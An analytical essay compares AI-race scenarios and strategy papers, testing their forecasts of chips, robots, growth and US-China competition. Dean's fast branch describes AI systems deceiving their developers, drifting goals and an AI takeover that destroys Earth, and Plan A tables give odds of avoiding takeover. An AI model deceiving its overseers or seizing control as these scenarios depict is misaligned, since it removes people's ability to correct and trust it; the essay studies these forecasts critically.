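**Returns may diminish.** The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* objects that explosive growth depends on a "knife edge". In the simplest models, output is proportional to capital raised to a power. If the power is exactly 1, growth continues at the same rate, and if it is slightly below 1, growth slows and eventually stops being explosive. This is a good reason to doubt endless growth, but it matters less over ten doublings of capital. With a power of 0.95, the growth rate would fall by only about 30% while capital grew a thousandfold.

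Binder looks for sources of diminishing returns and finds that mining is only about 1% of output, so costlier ores would barely slow growth. Cheap oil would run out once the economy had grown severalfold. At today's costs, an economy that replaced fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants would double closer to every two years than every year.

Binder expects regulation to slow the robot build-up but thinks stopping it would be very hard. If one American state banned the robots, companies would build them in the next one. If the United States gave them up and China didn't, China would soon have a far larger industrial base. Even if both countries banned them, they would have to stop every other country from acquiring the technology. In a conversation titled *How fast is post-AGI growth?*, he said output could double roughly every year even under heavy regulation.

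Binder's argument is more convincing about whether an industrial explosion happens than about which country has it first. Competition might eventually make American officials waive permits for factories and power plants, but China could waive them sooner. If growth matched Binder's rate and the two countries started with equal industry and equally good AI, a two-year American delay would give China the fourfold advantage he describes.

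## Scenarios in which robots are built before superintelligence

In *AI 2027*, robots arrive in large numbers only once superintelligence exists to design and direct them, so China's factories have little time to matter. If superintelligence did not arrive until the 2030s, companies could spend years putting robots with less capable AI into factories, homes and construction sites. China could use those years to turn its manufacturing lead into more robots, power plants and chips. Two scenarios published in November 2025 describe such a future, one by a co-author of *AI 2027* and the other by a developer of AI for robots.

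### Three days of work by an AI 2027 co-author

Romeo Dean, who estimated chip production for AI 2027, wrote *A 2032 Takeoff Story* (2025) on three Sundays. He considers it a very central story of how he expects AI to develop, but warns that parts are poorly researched and the endings are weak.

Dean looked into some of the facts while writing the story and changed several of his views before he posted it. The story's dates for China mastering lithography were his median forecast when he wrote them, but he now gives only about a 30% chance that China moves that fast. He also expects China to have 4 to 10 times as many robots as the United States, compared with 5 times as many in the story. He describes his lithography forecast as mildly informed and his robot forecast as mostly intuition. The story's numbers are therefore weak evidence about the 2030s, but they are explicit enough for readers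 to check whether they support its endings.

### Why the robots come first

In the story, AI becomes a huge business years before it can do AI research. The four leading American companies together earn about $100 billion a year in early 2026, $1 trillion in late 2028 and $10 trillion in late 2032. They compete for users because user feedback is the data they need most to improve their products.

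Coding agents improve more slowly than the companies had hoped. In early 2030 the best of them can reliably finish realistic coding tasks that take a person about eight hours. They replace much entry-level programming and speed up AI research by 40%. Longer, more complex jobs are harder to learn because companies have no cheap, automatic way to tell whether an AI did them well. The superhuman coder doesn't arrive until January 2033.

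Robots overcome a similar shortage of training data in 2028, when AI systems that generate realistic video let them practise in simulated worlds for hours at a time. Robot models had used about a hundredth as much compute as language models, and developers close most of that gap within a year. Dean grades robots from level 0, for those that repeat a scripted motion, to level 4, for those that can do skilled work that depends on force, such as plumbing. Most robots are at level 0 in 2024. By 2032 most are at level 3, meaning they can do low-skill work with their hands, and many of them work in construction and installation.

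Dean no longer expects generated video to be the main source of training data. He thinks it more likely that AI will help programmers build conventional simulations, that companies will pay people to work while wearing cameras and sensors, or that warehouses full of robots will practise while an AI judges the results. The last two methods need cheap workers or cheap robots, so this change would probably help China.

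### Subsidies and the lithography timetable

In 2025 the Chinese government pushes companies to use domestic AI chips. After a year of software faults, officials see how far behind the chips are, and in late 2026 they raise subsidies for the whole supply chain from about $40 billion a year (1% of the national budget) to $120 billion (3%). The money goes to Huawei, SMIC, and Chinese makers of memory and chip-making equipment. Some of them use it to hire engineers from Taiwan, Japan and South Korea, while state hackers focus more on ASML.

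Dean measures progress in lithography by how many years China is behind ASML. Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment announced a DUV machine for 28-nanometre chips in 2023, and ASML had reached that stage in 2008, so he starts with a gap of 15 years. In his scenario, China can mass-produce 7-nanometre chips with its own DUV machines by late 2027, about as good as American chips of 2020. It makes 5- and 3-nanometre chips with its own EUV machines by early 2031 and catches up completely in early 2034. These dates imply that China's progress speeds up steadily.

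| Period | Years behind ASML at the start | Years behind ASML at the end | Average Chinese speed as a multiple of ASML's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to late 2027 | 15 | 13 | 1.5 |
| Late 2027 to early 2031 | 13 | 8 | 2.4 |
| Early 2031 to early 2034 | 8 | 0 | 3.7 |

The acceleration greatly changes the result. If China moved at twice ASML's speed throughout, it would close the 15-year gap in 2038.

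Part of the acceleration comes from a change in the machines Dean compares. The 8-year gap in 2031 is for prototypes of High-NA EUV, a newer generation that prints finer lines. ASML delivered its first High-NA machine at the end of 2023. Measured by mass production with ordinary EUV, which chipmakers began in 2019, China would be 12 years behind in 2031, only slightly closer than in 2027.

Dean's story also gives China a much larger advantage over ASML in money than in staff. He estimates that ASML spent about $30 billion on research from 2000 to 2024, adjusted for inflation, and used about 300,000 employee-years, an average of 12,000 a year. In the story, two Chinese lithography programmes each spend more than $10 billion a year and employ about 10,000 people. Together they would match ASML's 25 years of spending in about 18 months, but they would need 15 years to match its labour.

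Chinese engineers can also take apart ASML's DUV machines and hire people who worked for ASML or its suppliers, and they already know which approach works. Those advantages could justify assuming that they progress about twice as fast as ASML did. Nearly four times as fast seems much less likely if progress depends on experienced engineers' time. Dean's later decision to lengthen his forecast fits that reasoning.

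### 200 million Chinese robots

By early 2029 both governments have a national AI strategy. China puts most of its money into research on chip-making equipment and also expands electricity generation and robot production. It is betting that, in the long term, robots will help build chip factories cheaply once its lithography is good enough.

In one scenario, the United States has more capital and compute than China but can't build power plants fast enough, because China controls nearly all the polysilicon for solar panels, gas turbine makers need two to three years to expand, and skilled construction workers are scarce. In 2028 American AI companies therefore build more computing capacity abroad than at home. Chinese spies get into the foreign data centres much more often than the domestic ones, so the electricity shortage also becomes a security problem.

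Dean gives these figures for early 2032.

| Robots in early 2032 | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Number in use | 200 million | 40 million |
| Price of each robot | $2,000 | $10,000 |
| Total value | $400 billion | $400 billion |
| In households | 20 million | 4 million |

China also makes another 100 million robots a year by then. The two fleets are worth the same amount, so China has five times as many robots only because its robots are cheaper.

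Dean starts from about 2 million Chinese robots in 2024 and assumes that the United States had a tenth as many, when it had about a fifth. With that correction, both fleets grow roughly a hundredfold in eight years, and China still has about five times as many robots as the United States. Its advantage becomes more important because the robots will by then be able to do general work, including building other factories.

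A hundredfold increase in eight years means doubling about every 14 months, compared with every 3.6 years at China's recent growth rate. Dean's rate is close to what Binder, and Davidson and Hadshar, calculated for an economy in which machines do all the work, but in Dean's scenario humans still do much of it.

China could afford 100 million robots a year at $2,000 each, which would cost $200 billion, or roughly 1% of its current economic output. The $2,000 price is more doubtful. Under Wright's law, a common rule of thumb, production costs fall by about 20% each time total production doubles. A hundredfold increase is 6.6 doublings, which would cut Dean's 2024 price of $20,000 to about $4,500. Reaching $2,000 would take a fall of 29% per doubling. At $4,500 each, $400 billion would buy about 90 million robots, which is a little more than twice the American number, rather than five times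 that number at $2,000 each.

Dean also gives rental prices of about $250 a month for a household robot and $1,000 a month for a construction robot. Before running costs, a $2,000 construction robot would pay for itself in two months and a $10,000 one in ten. Buyers in both countries would have good reason to want more, so the number of robots in the story probably depends on how fast factories can make them and how much useful work they can do.

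### Checking China's lead in chip production

The gap in chips is wider at the start. In 2025 China makes a tenth as much AI computing power as the Western supply chain, which includes the factories in Taiwan and South Korea. By early 2031 it makes half as much. China by then makes more wafers at 7 nanometres or better than the Western supply chain does, but most Western wafers are at 2 nanometres or better and carry more computing power.

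If the Western lead in output shrinks from 10 times to 2 times in six years, China's output grows about 31% a year relative to Western output, close to Dean's figure of 30%. At that rate China catches up after another 2.6 years, around the end of 2033. In the slow-takeoff branch of the story, Dean has China's output grow eightfold from 2031 to early 2034 while Western output grows fourfold.

| Start of year | China's yearly output (2031 = 1) | Western yearly output | Western output as a multiple of China's |
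|---|---|---|---|
| 2031 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2032 | 2 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| 2033 | 4 | 5 | 1.3 |
| 2034 | 8 | 8 | 1 |

These figures show the two sides level in early 2034, although Dean writes that China has pulled ahead. They also show China gaining on the US by 26% a year, more slowly than before 2031. Dean attributes China's growth to robots that build and help run chip factories, but the figures don't show China catching up any faster.

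Even if China matched Western chip production, it would have a smaller stock of chips. If Western output had also grown 1.6-fold a year before 2031, the West would have made about 1.5 times as many H100e as China by early 2034. China could still have the largest single project. If it pooled two thirds of its compute and the leading American company held 15-20% of the world total, the shares that the AI Futures Project assumed for 2027, the Chinese project would have about 1.3 to 1.8 times as much compute as that company.

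At Dean's prices, Chinese companies would be buying 1.7 to 2.5 times as many H100e as American companies in early 2034, although the production figures imply that the two sides make the same number. An American company pays $2,500 for an H100e that costs $1,000 to make, while a Chinese company pays the production cost of $500. American companies spend two to three times as much in total, so for every billion dollars that Chinese companies spend on 2 million H100e, American companies spend $2-3 billion on 0.8 to 1.2 million.

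Both sets of figures can be right only if American companies buy 40-60% of Western output and other countries take the rest. The AI Futures Project estimates that Americans had almost 90% of the advanced AI chips outside China in 2024. Such a large shift to other buyers seems unlikely, and Dean doesn't mention one.

Manufacturing costs account for only a factor of two in the price gap. The rest is profit for Western suppliers, and Dean expects Nvidia to be one of four dominant American companies, so much of that money would stay in the American AI industry. If American companies could buy chips at cost, their spending would pay for 1 to 1.5 times as many as China's. But extra money buys more chips only when factories have the capacity to make them. The production figures are therefore the better guide to how much new compute each country gets in 2034, and by those figures the two countries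 get roughly equal amounts.

China's position in 2034 also depends on lithography dates that Dean no longer considers the most likely. If China's output had gained on the West's by 15% a year since 2025 instead of 31%, the West would still make almost three times as much as China in early 2034.

### The fast branch: the United States wins and loses control

The story splits in January 2033, when a leading American company has a superhuman coder. In the fast branch, this AI, SuperCoder-1, also roughly matches a typical researcher at the company in research taste, the ability to judge which ideas and experiments are worth pursuing.

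The company has about 400 million H100e, four times the world total in Dean's earlier forecast for the end of 2027. It used 20 million for its own research in 2032 and now uses 100 million to run SuperCoder-1 and its experiments. A month later, an improved version matches the best human researchers. By April, a further version exceeds them and helps invent algorithms that need about a thousandth as much data to learn.

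Chinese spies obtain the code and algorithms for SuperCoder-1, but these are of limited use because the company trained the model for more than six months on data from its users, and China can't quickly repeat that training. The company's development clusters protect the model weights well. Spies have access to many of the data centres that serve customers around the world, but the company hasn't yet deployed the model there.

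Company staff discover that the new AI systems are deceiving them. They restrict what the systems can do while still getting useful work from them, and delay the next training run for about two months to work on safety. By July they fear that competitors have found or stolen the same algorithms, and have persuaded themselves that they can train the AI to love humans. By the end of the summer, about eight months after the superhuman coder, the new model, Brain-Like-1, is far more intelligent than humans.

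Brain-Like-1 is fond of people at first and gives them extraordinary technology, but its goals change over time. It spreads through space, turning matter, and eventually Earth, into machinery for its own satisfaction. China's 200 million robots have no effect on this outcome. The US government has little effect either, because it knows little about what the companies are doing and the leading company decides how fast to go.

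Dean reports in a footnote that Kokotajlo was not persuaded by how control fails in the scenario. Kokotajlo asked why the AI would get bored with people or want to destroy Earth. He suggested instead that an AI able to learn so much from so little data might have unstable goals, just as reading certain books at the right age can permanently change a person. Copies of the AI would go through the equivalent of a century of cultural change in less than a year, and might realize too late that their values had drifted from human ones.

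### The slow branch: China gets ahead during the delay

In the slow branch, the new discovery is online learning, which lets AI systems learn on the job and share what they learn between copies. Their research taste now improves mainly through experience. Chinese spies report the method early, and several Chinese and American companies develop it independently within months. In late 2033, the AI systems in both countries still have less research taste than most human researchers at AI companies.

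The two governments hold a summit and agree to keep people in control of military AI and to ban some uses of AI in biology and chemistry. Both secretly break the agreement, and each learns from its spies that the other has done so.

China's chip output reaches the Western level in early 2034. China also has five times as many AI researchers, or twice as many after adjusting for quality. The AI Futures Project had played down this kind of talent gap, but it matters here because AI hasn't yet replaced researchers and Dean assumes that research taste is one of the limits on progress.

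By late 2034 the US government expects to lose and starts to sabotage Chinese AI companies with less concern about being caught. China discovers the attacks, blockades Taiwan and uses its larger spy network to strike back. The blockade cuts the US supply of new chips by 40%, even though much chip production has already moved to the United States. China fully automates AI research by the end of 2034, and American AI systems almost reach the same level.

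The delay may have helped China. Dean says that in this branch superintelligence would normally come about 18 months after the superhuman coder, or around mid-2034. Instead it comes in June 2035, after about a year of sabotage on both sides. In mid-2034 the two countries would have had similar chip output, and the American stock of chips would still have been larger. The extra year favours China, whose output is growing faster in this story. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang had hoped that the threat of sabotage would stop a bid for superintelligence, but here the United States carries out its threat and the Chinese project survives.

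China leads the United States by only about four months, but the US has not yet matched even the AI researcher China had in April. The Chinese researchers have kept their AI obedient because its design is close enough to older neural networks that a decade of safety research still applies. The Chinese AI spends about half of its resources on safety research from April to June, then proposes a superintelligence that is only moderately more capable than itself but needs extremely little compute to run.

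The Chinese government gives this superintelligence control of nearly a billion robots, five times as many as China had in early 2032. The number of robots had been doubling about every 19 months, but under the superintelligence, robots, drones and compute all double every month. The AI builds an air defence system that can stop nuclear missiles. The United States threatens to attack, sees that the attack would fail and surrenders. China then governs the world through its AI, lets other countries keep their land and offers everyone a share of the resources in space. In Dean's summary at the start of the story, China instead wins a war of drones and robots.

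A one-month doubling time is much shorter than the six years that Davidson and Hadshar give for the latest doubling of the world's robots. If growth began with a one-year doubling time and sped up as in their middle estimate, it would reach monthly doubling only after the number of robots had grown about 1,700-fold. Material production would also have to keep up. If each robot weighed 50 kilograms and were mostly steel, a billion new robots in the first month would need about 50 million tonnes of material. China now makes a little over 80 million tonnes of steel a month. The next doubling would need 100 million tonnes, so the steel industry would have to expand almost as fast as the number of robots.

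Dean relies on the superintelligence to remove such limits through new mining methods and materials. However, China might not need monthly doubling to win. If the United States never got its own superintelligence, a billion robots and a working missile defence could be enough. The defence is the more important assumption, because without it nuclear missiles would still deter China however many robots it had.

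### Why Dean pairs speed with the winner

The story has an American victory that ends in lost control and a Chinese victory in which people stay in charge. Dean says he doesn't think China is inherently more likely to control its AI. He thinks the speed of takeoff affects both who wins and whether people keep control. A fast takeoff favours the United States, which starts with more compute, but leaves less time to make the AI safe. A slow takeoff gives China time to catch up in compute and expand its industry, and China has more robots and people for AI to learn from. A slow takeoff also leaves more time to work out how to control AI.

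The link between speed and control is easier to defend. The fast branch lasts eight months, which leaves little time to test a new kind of AI, while the slow branch lasts about two and a half years. The extra time makes careful work possible, though it may not be enough if competition stops a country from using it for safety.

The link between speed and the winner is weaker than it first appears from Dean's numbers. If the West had made 1.9 times as many H100e as China by early 2033, as his growth rates imply, a Chinese project with two thirds of China's chips would already have 1.1 to 1.5 times as much compute as a company with 15-20% of the world total. An American win in the fast branch then depends on China not having pooled its chips, or on the American company's user data and better AI. Dean gives the company an exclusive model that China can't copy in time, so his story does explain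 the American lead, though not mainly through compute.

China's robots also help less directly than his explanation implies, mainly by making chips cheaper and more plentiful. In the slow branch, AI systems gain research taste by working at AI companies, and folding laundry or installing pipes would teach them little about choosing experiments. The robots' contribution would be small if construction took years, if Chinese lithography stayed behind, or if takeoff came a year or two earlier.

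### Android Dreams starts from robotics

*Android Dreams*, published on 13 November 2025, takes the idea of a slow takeoff further. Its author had spent the previous year building AI for robots at Optimus, Tesla's humanoid programme, and at Dyna Robotics. The author modelled the scenario on *Situational Awareness* and AI 2027 and borrowed the names OpenBrain and DeepCent.

In a launch message reproduced in *Research Notes*, the author predicted general robot intelligence by 2031 and more robots than people by 2045. Factories worldwide had about 5 million robots in 2025. To outnumber more than 9 billion people by 2045, robots would have to double almost 11 times, or once every 22 months. This is slower than the 14-month doubling time in Dean's story, but several times faster than recent growth.

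The scenario focuses on collecting training data, because the largest dataset of robot actions is less than 0.01% the size of the text used to train a leading language model. Waytek, a fictional American start-up, first records people operating robots by remote control and later uses wearable exoskeletons that cost about $5,000 each. Its robots learn narrow jobs such as sorting packages, and it rents them out by the hour. By 2030 it has more than 100,000 robots and annual revenue of about $10 billion, or roughly $100,000 per robot. That is plausible for a machine that works almost as fast as a person for most of the day and night.

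Another American company, Noumena, trains humanoid robots on videos of people at work. This method needs only two to four $75 cameras per worker and can train the robots for harder work in factories, on farms and on building sites. OpenBrain finally trains a general robot model on ordinary video, which removes the need to collect examples for every job.

### Cheap Chinese parts decide who makes the robots

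In *Android Dreams*, American companies lead in robot AI but depend on Chinese hardware from the beginning. The scenario assumes that China has twice the energy production and ten times the manufacturing capacity of the United States. China's manufacturing value added is only about 1.7 times that of the United States, though the ratio in steel is about ten.

Chinese costs fall by 20% with each doubling of production, so every robot that an American company orders lowers its Chinese competitors' costs. Actuators, the motors and gears that move a robot's joints, eventually cost roughly a twentieth as much in China as in the United States. The price of a Chinese harmonic drive, a precision gear unit, falls from $250 to $100. At 20% per doubling, that takes about four doublings, or about 17 times as much total production.

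The US government responds by subsidizing actuators, copying how China came to dominate rare-earth magnets with about $10 billion in subsidies. The scenario focuses on actuators because they account for 30-50% of a robot's cost, and about 60% of the cost of manufacturing them is human labour, which robots could replace.

Automation alone would not close the US cost gap with China. If robots did all the labour for free, an American actuator would still cost 40% as much as before, which would reduce a twentyfold cost disadvantage to eightfold. The whole robot would be only 18-30% cheaper. China could also automate its factories. The United States would need much larger production volumes, cheaper materials or restrictions on Chinese imports, though such restrictions might slow its own use of robots.

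The American government also worries about backdoors in millions of Chinese robots in the United States. Banning the robots would protect the country from sabotage but deprive its companies of cheap hardware. The author doesn't say how the government chooses.

### A rivalry that nobody wins

In *Android Dreams*, China's largest humanoid company, Unioak, makes thousands of robots a week from 2027 to 2032. Chinese companies reach millions a week only after general robot intelligence, which the scenario places between 2031 and 2045. *Android Dreams* forecasts that self-reinforcing growth in robot production will take 10 to 15 years to begin, because factory design, ordinary machinery, raw materials and the people who process them all hold it back. In Dean's story, China already makes about 2 million robots of all kinds a week in 2032.

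OpenBrain achieves general robot intelligence first, but DeepCent buys Unioak and also develops it for the Chinese government. The American head start brings no lasting advantage, because the number of robots now depends on factories. The author thinks the United States can compete only if it already dominates some critical part of the supply chain, such as actuators.

In one scenario, China dominates manufacturing and the United States dominates computing and AI software by 2045. Proxy wars continue elsewhere, but the two countries need each other and neither takes control. The larger conflict is between citizens and AI companies, as unemployment approaches 90%. Superintelligence appears only after 2045, and robots help it by carrying out experiments. The author expects it to keep human interests in mind and gradually take over society's decisions.

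This balance depends on no intelligence explosion occurring. In the scenario, OpenBrain solves the last obstacle to human-level AI on computers in 2029, yet superintelligence takes at least another 16 years. The author's only explanation is that a shortage of compute limits how fast AI can improve itself. In both versions of Dean's story, superintelligence arrives less than three years after a superhuman coder. If the AI of 2029 could improve that quickly, the country with the better AI would have superintelligence by about 2032, before Chinese companies were making millions of robots a week.

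## Scenarios and strategy papers of 2026

In 2026, two groups used scenarios to argue for different US policies on the AI race with China. Anthropic wants the government to lengthen the American lead in AI by keeping American chips and models away from China. The AI Futures Project wants it to give up most of that lead in return for a slowdown that each country can verify. Both groups start from an American advantage in compute, but their scenarios allow very different amounts of time for China's manufacturing capacity to affect the outcome.

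### Anthropic's two versions of 2028

Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) contains two short scenarios. In one, the United States tightens its policies in 2026, and by 2028 American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones. In the other, Washington leaves the gaps in its controls open or widens them, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. Anthropic estimated that American models were at least several months ahead when it wrote the paper. It says a lead of 12 to 24 months "may be possible" if the United States and its allies act quickly.

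Anthropic's first proposal is to enforce chip controls better. Chinese companies smuggle American chips. They also rent chips in foreign data centres, which is legal because US law covers the sale of chips but not remote access to them. The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 to extend the law to remote access, but the Senate had not passed the bill when Anthropic wrote. Anthropic also wants tighter limits on chip-making equipment and its maintenance.

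Anthropic's second proposal is about distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. Anthropic accuses Chinese companies of opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models. It wants Congress to clarify that this is illegal and make it easier for American companies to share information about it. Finally, it wants the government to promote American AI abroad so that other countries don't come to depend on Chinese systems.

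The compute figures roughly support the lead that Anthropic hopes for. The company cites a study estimating that tighter controls would give the United States about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. At Amodei's estimate that a given level of AI becomes four times cheaper each year, an 11-fold shortage would delay China by about 21 months. That calculation compares whole countries. If China pooled two thirds of its compute, and the leading American company had 20–27% of the American total, as the AI Futures Project assumed for 2027, the largest American project would have 3.3 to 4.4 times as much compute as the largest Chinese one, and the delay would be 10 to 13 months. The upper half of Anthropic's range therefore depends on China not consolidating its compute, and neither scenario includes such consolidation.

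Anthropic expects the gap in chip production to widen. It cites an analysis in which Huawei's output equals 4% of Nvidia's in total computing power in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Dean's story, written six months earlier, instead has China's output gaining on the West's every year from 2025. The two forecasts are not exactly comparable, because Huawei and Nvidia are not the only chip designers in China and the West.

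### Adoption in place of factories

In Anthropic's near-tie scenario, China's models are slightly worse than American ones, but China gains the advantage because its companies, army and security services adopt AI faster. Huawei and Alibaba also build cheap data centres around the world. They can spare older Chinese chips for this because American chips, some bought legally and some smuggled, serve much of the Chinese market. So selling American chips to China would help Huawei abroad, which is a less obvious argument for export controls than the usual one about training AI models.

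Factories and robots play almost no part in Anthropic's paper. It lists cheap energy among China's strengths and mentions the Chinese government's interest in "embodied intelligence", meaning AI in robots and other machines. It treats both as aids to developing or adopting AI, and doesn't count robots or consider how quickly either country could build more. It expects better AI to shorten research in semiconductors, biotechnology and materials, and so to widen the American lead in military technology, but the resulting designs would still have to be manufactured. The omission matters little for a scenario that ends in 2028, since China's robot stock would take 3.6 years to double at its recent rate. It matters more for the paper's larger claim that a lead in 2028 would let democracies set the rules afterwards.

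Anthropic has a commercial interest in this advice because it sells AI models that compete with cheap Chinese ones. It would benefit from weaker Chinese competitors, a ban on copying models like its own, and government help with exports. The chip figures come from outside analyses, so readers can check them without relying on the company. Its prediction that China will be more willing to talk about safety when it is far behind has no comparable support.

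### Plan A

The AI Futures Project also expects China to be willing to negotiate if it is behind, and bases a much more ambitious plan on that expectation. *AI 2040*, subtitled *Plan A*, came out on 9 July 2026, and the group calls it a recommendation and not a prediction. In its scenario, a verified agreement between the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Thomas Larsen led the work on the plan, with Dean, Lifland, Kokotajlo, Brendan Halstead and Ryan Greenblatt.

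The story assumes a wise US government, while other countries pursue their own interests and cheat when it benefits them. In *What Is AI 2040?*, a guide to the scenario, the Japanese consultant Ryuta Hamamoto (2026) describes this as a test of the policy and notes that the group thinks most AI proposals fall apart once someone tries to write a detailed story in which they succeed. Kokotajlo gives an earlier date than Larsen's 2030. His median for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028, according to Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who summarized an interview with him for the 80,000 Hours podcast.

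In 2029, an American president proposes ending the race and China accepts. Both countries stop all new training runs for the rest of the year but keep using the models they have. Research restarts in 2030 under rules that slow it down and make almost all of it public. AI then improves gradually until 2035, when it matches top human experts in every field. The countries hold it at that level while AI systems and people work out how to make smarter AI safe. A cautious expansion towards superintelligence begins in 2040.

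### How the two countries count each other's chips

Scott Alexander, who rewrote parts of the scenario but is not listed as an author, explains the deal in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. The US and Chinese governments begin with new AI chips, which few companies design, Nvidia and Huawei among them, and few factories can make. Both governments order those firms to deliver only to licensed customers, and auditors from both countries check the factories' shipments.

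The governments then look for existing chips, using sales records, satellite images and the power supplies of large data centres. Owners who bought more than 10,000 H100e, worth about $100 million, declare their holdings first. Within a year the governments have accounted for every company with more than 0.001% of world compute, or about 2,800 H100e. They move the chips into licensed data centres, which Alexander calls whitesites, where inspectors from the rival country can check what the chips are running.

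Alexander writes that the governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips, so the United States could be confident of auditing at least 98.5% of China's. Hamamoto points out that in the scenario itself, each side is confident after the first year that the other is hiding no more than about 1%, a slightly different figure.

The missing 1.5% of Chinese compute would be about 630,000 H100e, six times the largest training cluster that Aschenbrenner listed for 2024. This estimate assumes that China has 15% of the world's compute, the AI Futures Project's earlier estimate, and that the world's stock is 280 million H100e, which follows if 2,800 H100e is 0.001% of it. The hidden chips' share of world compute would shrink because new chips go only to audited sites. World compute reaches 60 billion H100e in 2034, and the hidden chips would then be about 0.001% of it.

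Alexander reports that a secret project would need more than ten years to produce an intelligence explosion. AI Futures Project estimates that such a project has a less than 10% chance of success. One reader of the group's blog replied that China would gain by signing and cheating even if the secret project failed, because the deal would slow America anyway. But China would get that slowdown without cheating, and discovery might end the agreement. The more worrying case is a government that thinks a chance of several percent at dominating the world is worth the risk.

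Some of the equipment doesn't exist yet, and Alexander thinks monitoring devices would take one or two years to develop. Rodriguez and Cox estimate that the hardware would initially cost single-digit billions of dollars, and that monitoring would then add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. These costs are tiny compared with the industry's spending, so development time and access to the sites matter more.

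### Data centres as hostages

If a deal lets compute grow for years and then collapses in 2034, the two countries start racing again with far more chips than they had in 2029, and the intelligence explosion goes faster than it would have without any agreement. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that if a deal collapsed, he wanted both countries to end up roughly where they were before it.

In *AI 2040*, the United States and China agree to build their new data centres where the other can easily reach them, with China building in Canada and the United States in Mongolia. If China broke the agreement, the United States and Canada would move to seize the Chinese data centres, and China would destroy the chips before they could be seized. American chips in Mongolia would face the same risk. *AI 2040* calls this mutually assured compute destruction. It resembles the sabotage threat that Hendrycks, Schmidt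 and Wang described, except that both governments agree to it in advance and choose the locations to make it work.

### Special economic zones that hold growth back

In *AI 2027*, governments use special economic zones to build robots as fast as possible. In Plan A, according to Astral Codex Ten, the United States, China and the other members agree to allow AI-assisted growth only inside zones that all of them monitor. Alexander argues that otherwise somebody could use a technology meant for curing cancer to make a weapon, and unequal growth could start a new arms race. If two economies started at the same size and one grew 150% a year while the other grew 100%, the first would be about nine times as large after ten years.

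The economy still grows very quickly. Hamamoto reports growth of about 50% in 2032, when robot production takes off, and Rodriguez and Cox give about 85% for 2032-33. The countries cap growth at one doubling a year through compute permits that companies can trade. According to a footnote that a reader quoted under the group's announcement, world output rises roughly 200-fold during the 2030s, despite what it calls severe negotiated limits on AI progress and robot production. That averages 70% a year, or a doubling every 16 months, which is fairly close to Binder's maximum for a fully automated economy. The early growth is harder to believe, because he expected the first doubling to take several years.

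These numbers also differ between accounts. Alexander gives a yearly dividend of $25,000 per person when payments begin in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035. Hamamoto, using the early October version, gives $45,000 in 2032 and about $1 million in 2035. The group says it is uncertain about the figures from its economic model and confident only of the general picture.

In Plan A, each country regulates its AI companies more than it owns them, and existing companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek continue to train models. Public research lets dozens of other companies catch up, so Plan A leads to less consolidation than any other scenario from this group. But governments gain a powerful view of what everyone does with AI. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026), an essay on LessWrong, calculates the consequences from the scenario's own limits, which allow only 100,000 H100e worldwide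 to run with a guarantee that nobody keeps users' data, another 100 million with a partial guarantee, and 100 billion with none. An author of the scenario replied that surveillance would be worse if the race continued, since fewer companies would control the best AI.

### Equal AI and unequal factories

In the scenario, China accepts the deal mainly because it is losing. In 2029 it has less compute and worse AI, and its leaders fear what the United States might do with superintelligence. They also worry about unemployment, unrest and AI that escapes control. China's industrial strength is not among either side's reasons for signing.

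The LessWrong essay objects that China may not see itself as losing. Its author estimates the American lead in models at about eight months and lists areas where China leads, among them batteries, solar panels, power plants, machine tools and robots. A government that doesn't expect defeat might not accept foreign inspectors to avoid it. One of the scenario's authors conceded that China would have less reason to sign if it caught up, but said the United States would then have more. This is a reasonable answer about which side would want a deal more, but it doesn't show that both would want one at the same time.

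A deal might also suit China better than the scenario implies. Aschenbrenner and Amodei both expected that China could pull ahead if the two countries had equally good AI. Plan A aims to make their AI equal by making algorithms public and having both countries raise the permitted level of AI at the same time and rate. If both could also double their robots at most once a year, China would keep its fivefold lead in robots indefinitely. The United States would keep its larger share of chips, but this would be a smaller advantage if everyone ran the same software than if it also had better models.

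American negotiators would therefore need China to accept a limit on robots about as badly as China needs the United States to accept one on AI, which gives China's factories real value in the bargaining. The group doesn't give a formula for sharing such limits. In its example of a dispute over a training method, the American president and Xi Jinping bargain and threaten each other until Xi agrees to a ban that binds both countries. A dispute over robot permits would presumably be settled the same way, with China in a stronger position.

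Electricity could strengthen China's position. Aschenbrenner estimated that each H100e needs about one kilowatt. Even if chips became ten times as efficient, 60 billion H100e would draw 6,000 gigawatts, while the whole world now generates about 3,500 on average. Meeting that demand would require new power plants within five years, and China builds them fastest.

The hostage data centre arrangement may favour China for a similar reason. The LessWrong author imagines China deliberately triggering the destruction because its economy depends less on AI chips than America's. After both countries lost their new compute, China would still have more factories and more workers who knew how to run them. That advantage would fade as automation spread. In *AI 2040*, AI systems and robots do about 20% of all work in 2032, measured by value, and 85% in 2035. By then a Chinese factory without compute might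 be nearly as useless as an American one.

The dividends, by contrast, favor the United States. People in other countries receive an average of $1,200 in 2032 and $9,000 in 2035, when the American payment is more than a hundred times larger. The group calls this a concession to political reality. If Chinese citizens receive anything close to those averages, it's hard to see why their government, which has the larger industrial base, would agree.

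### The plans without a deal

*AI 2040* also sketches what would happen if the president chose differently in 2029. Lifland estimated how each plan would turn out if the government attempted it from early 2029, though he says he is "very much not confident" in the exact numbers. The last column gives the range of five authors' estimates of how likely each plan is to happen. Takeoff here means the period from an automated coder to AI capable of taking over.

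| Plan | What the United States does | Takeoff | Chance of avoiding an AI takeover | Chance of a great future | Chance it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Makes a verified deal with China | about 6 years | 72% | 42% | 3-15% |
| B | Sabotages China's AI | 2-3 years | 50% | 25% | 8-15% |
| C+ | Regulates AI at home | about 1.5 years | 45% | 25% | 8-25% |
| C | Lets the leading company spend some of its lead on safety | about 1.1 years | 40% | 20% | 10-20% |
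| D | Races | about 1 year | 25% | 10% | 25-50% |

Another option, Plan S, halts progress at the frontier for years. Lifland gave no figures for it. One author wrote in the AI Futures Project's discussion on LessWrong that it might even be better than Plan A.

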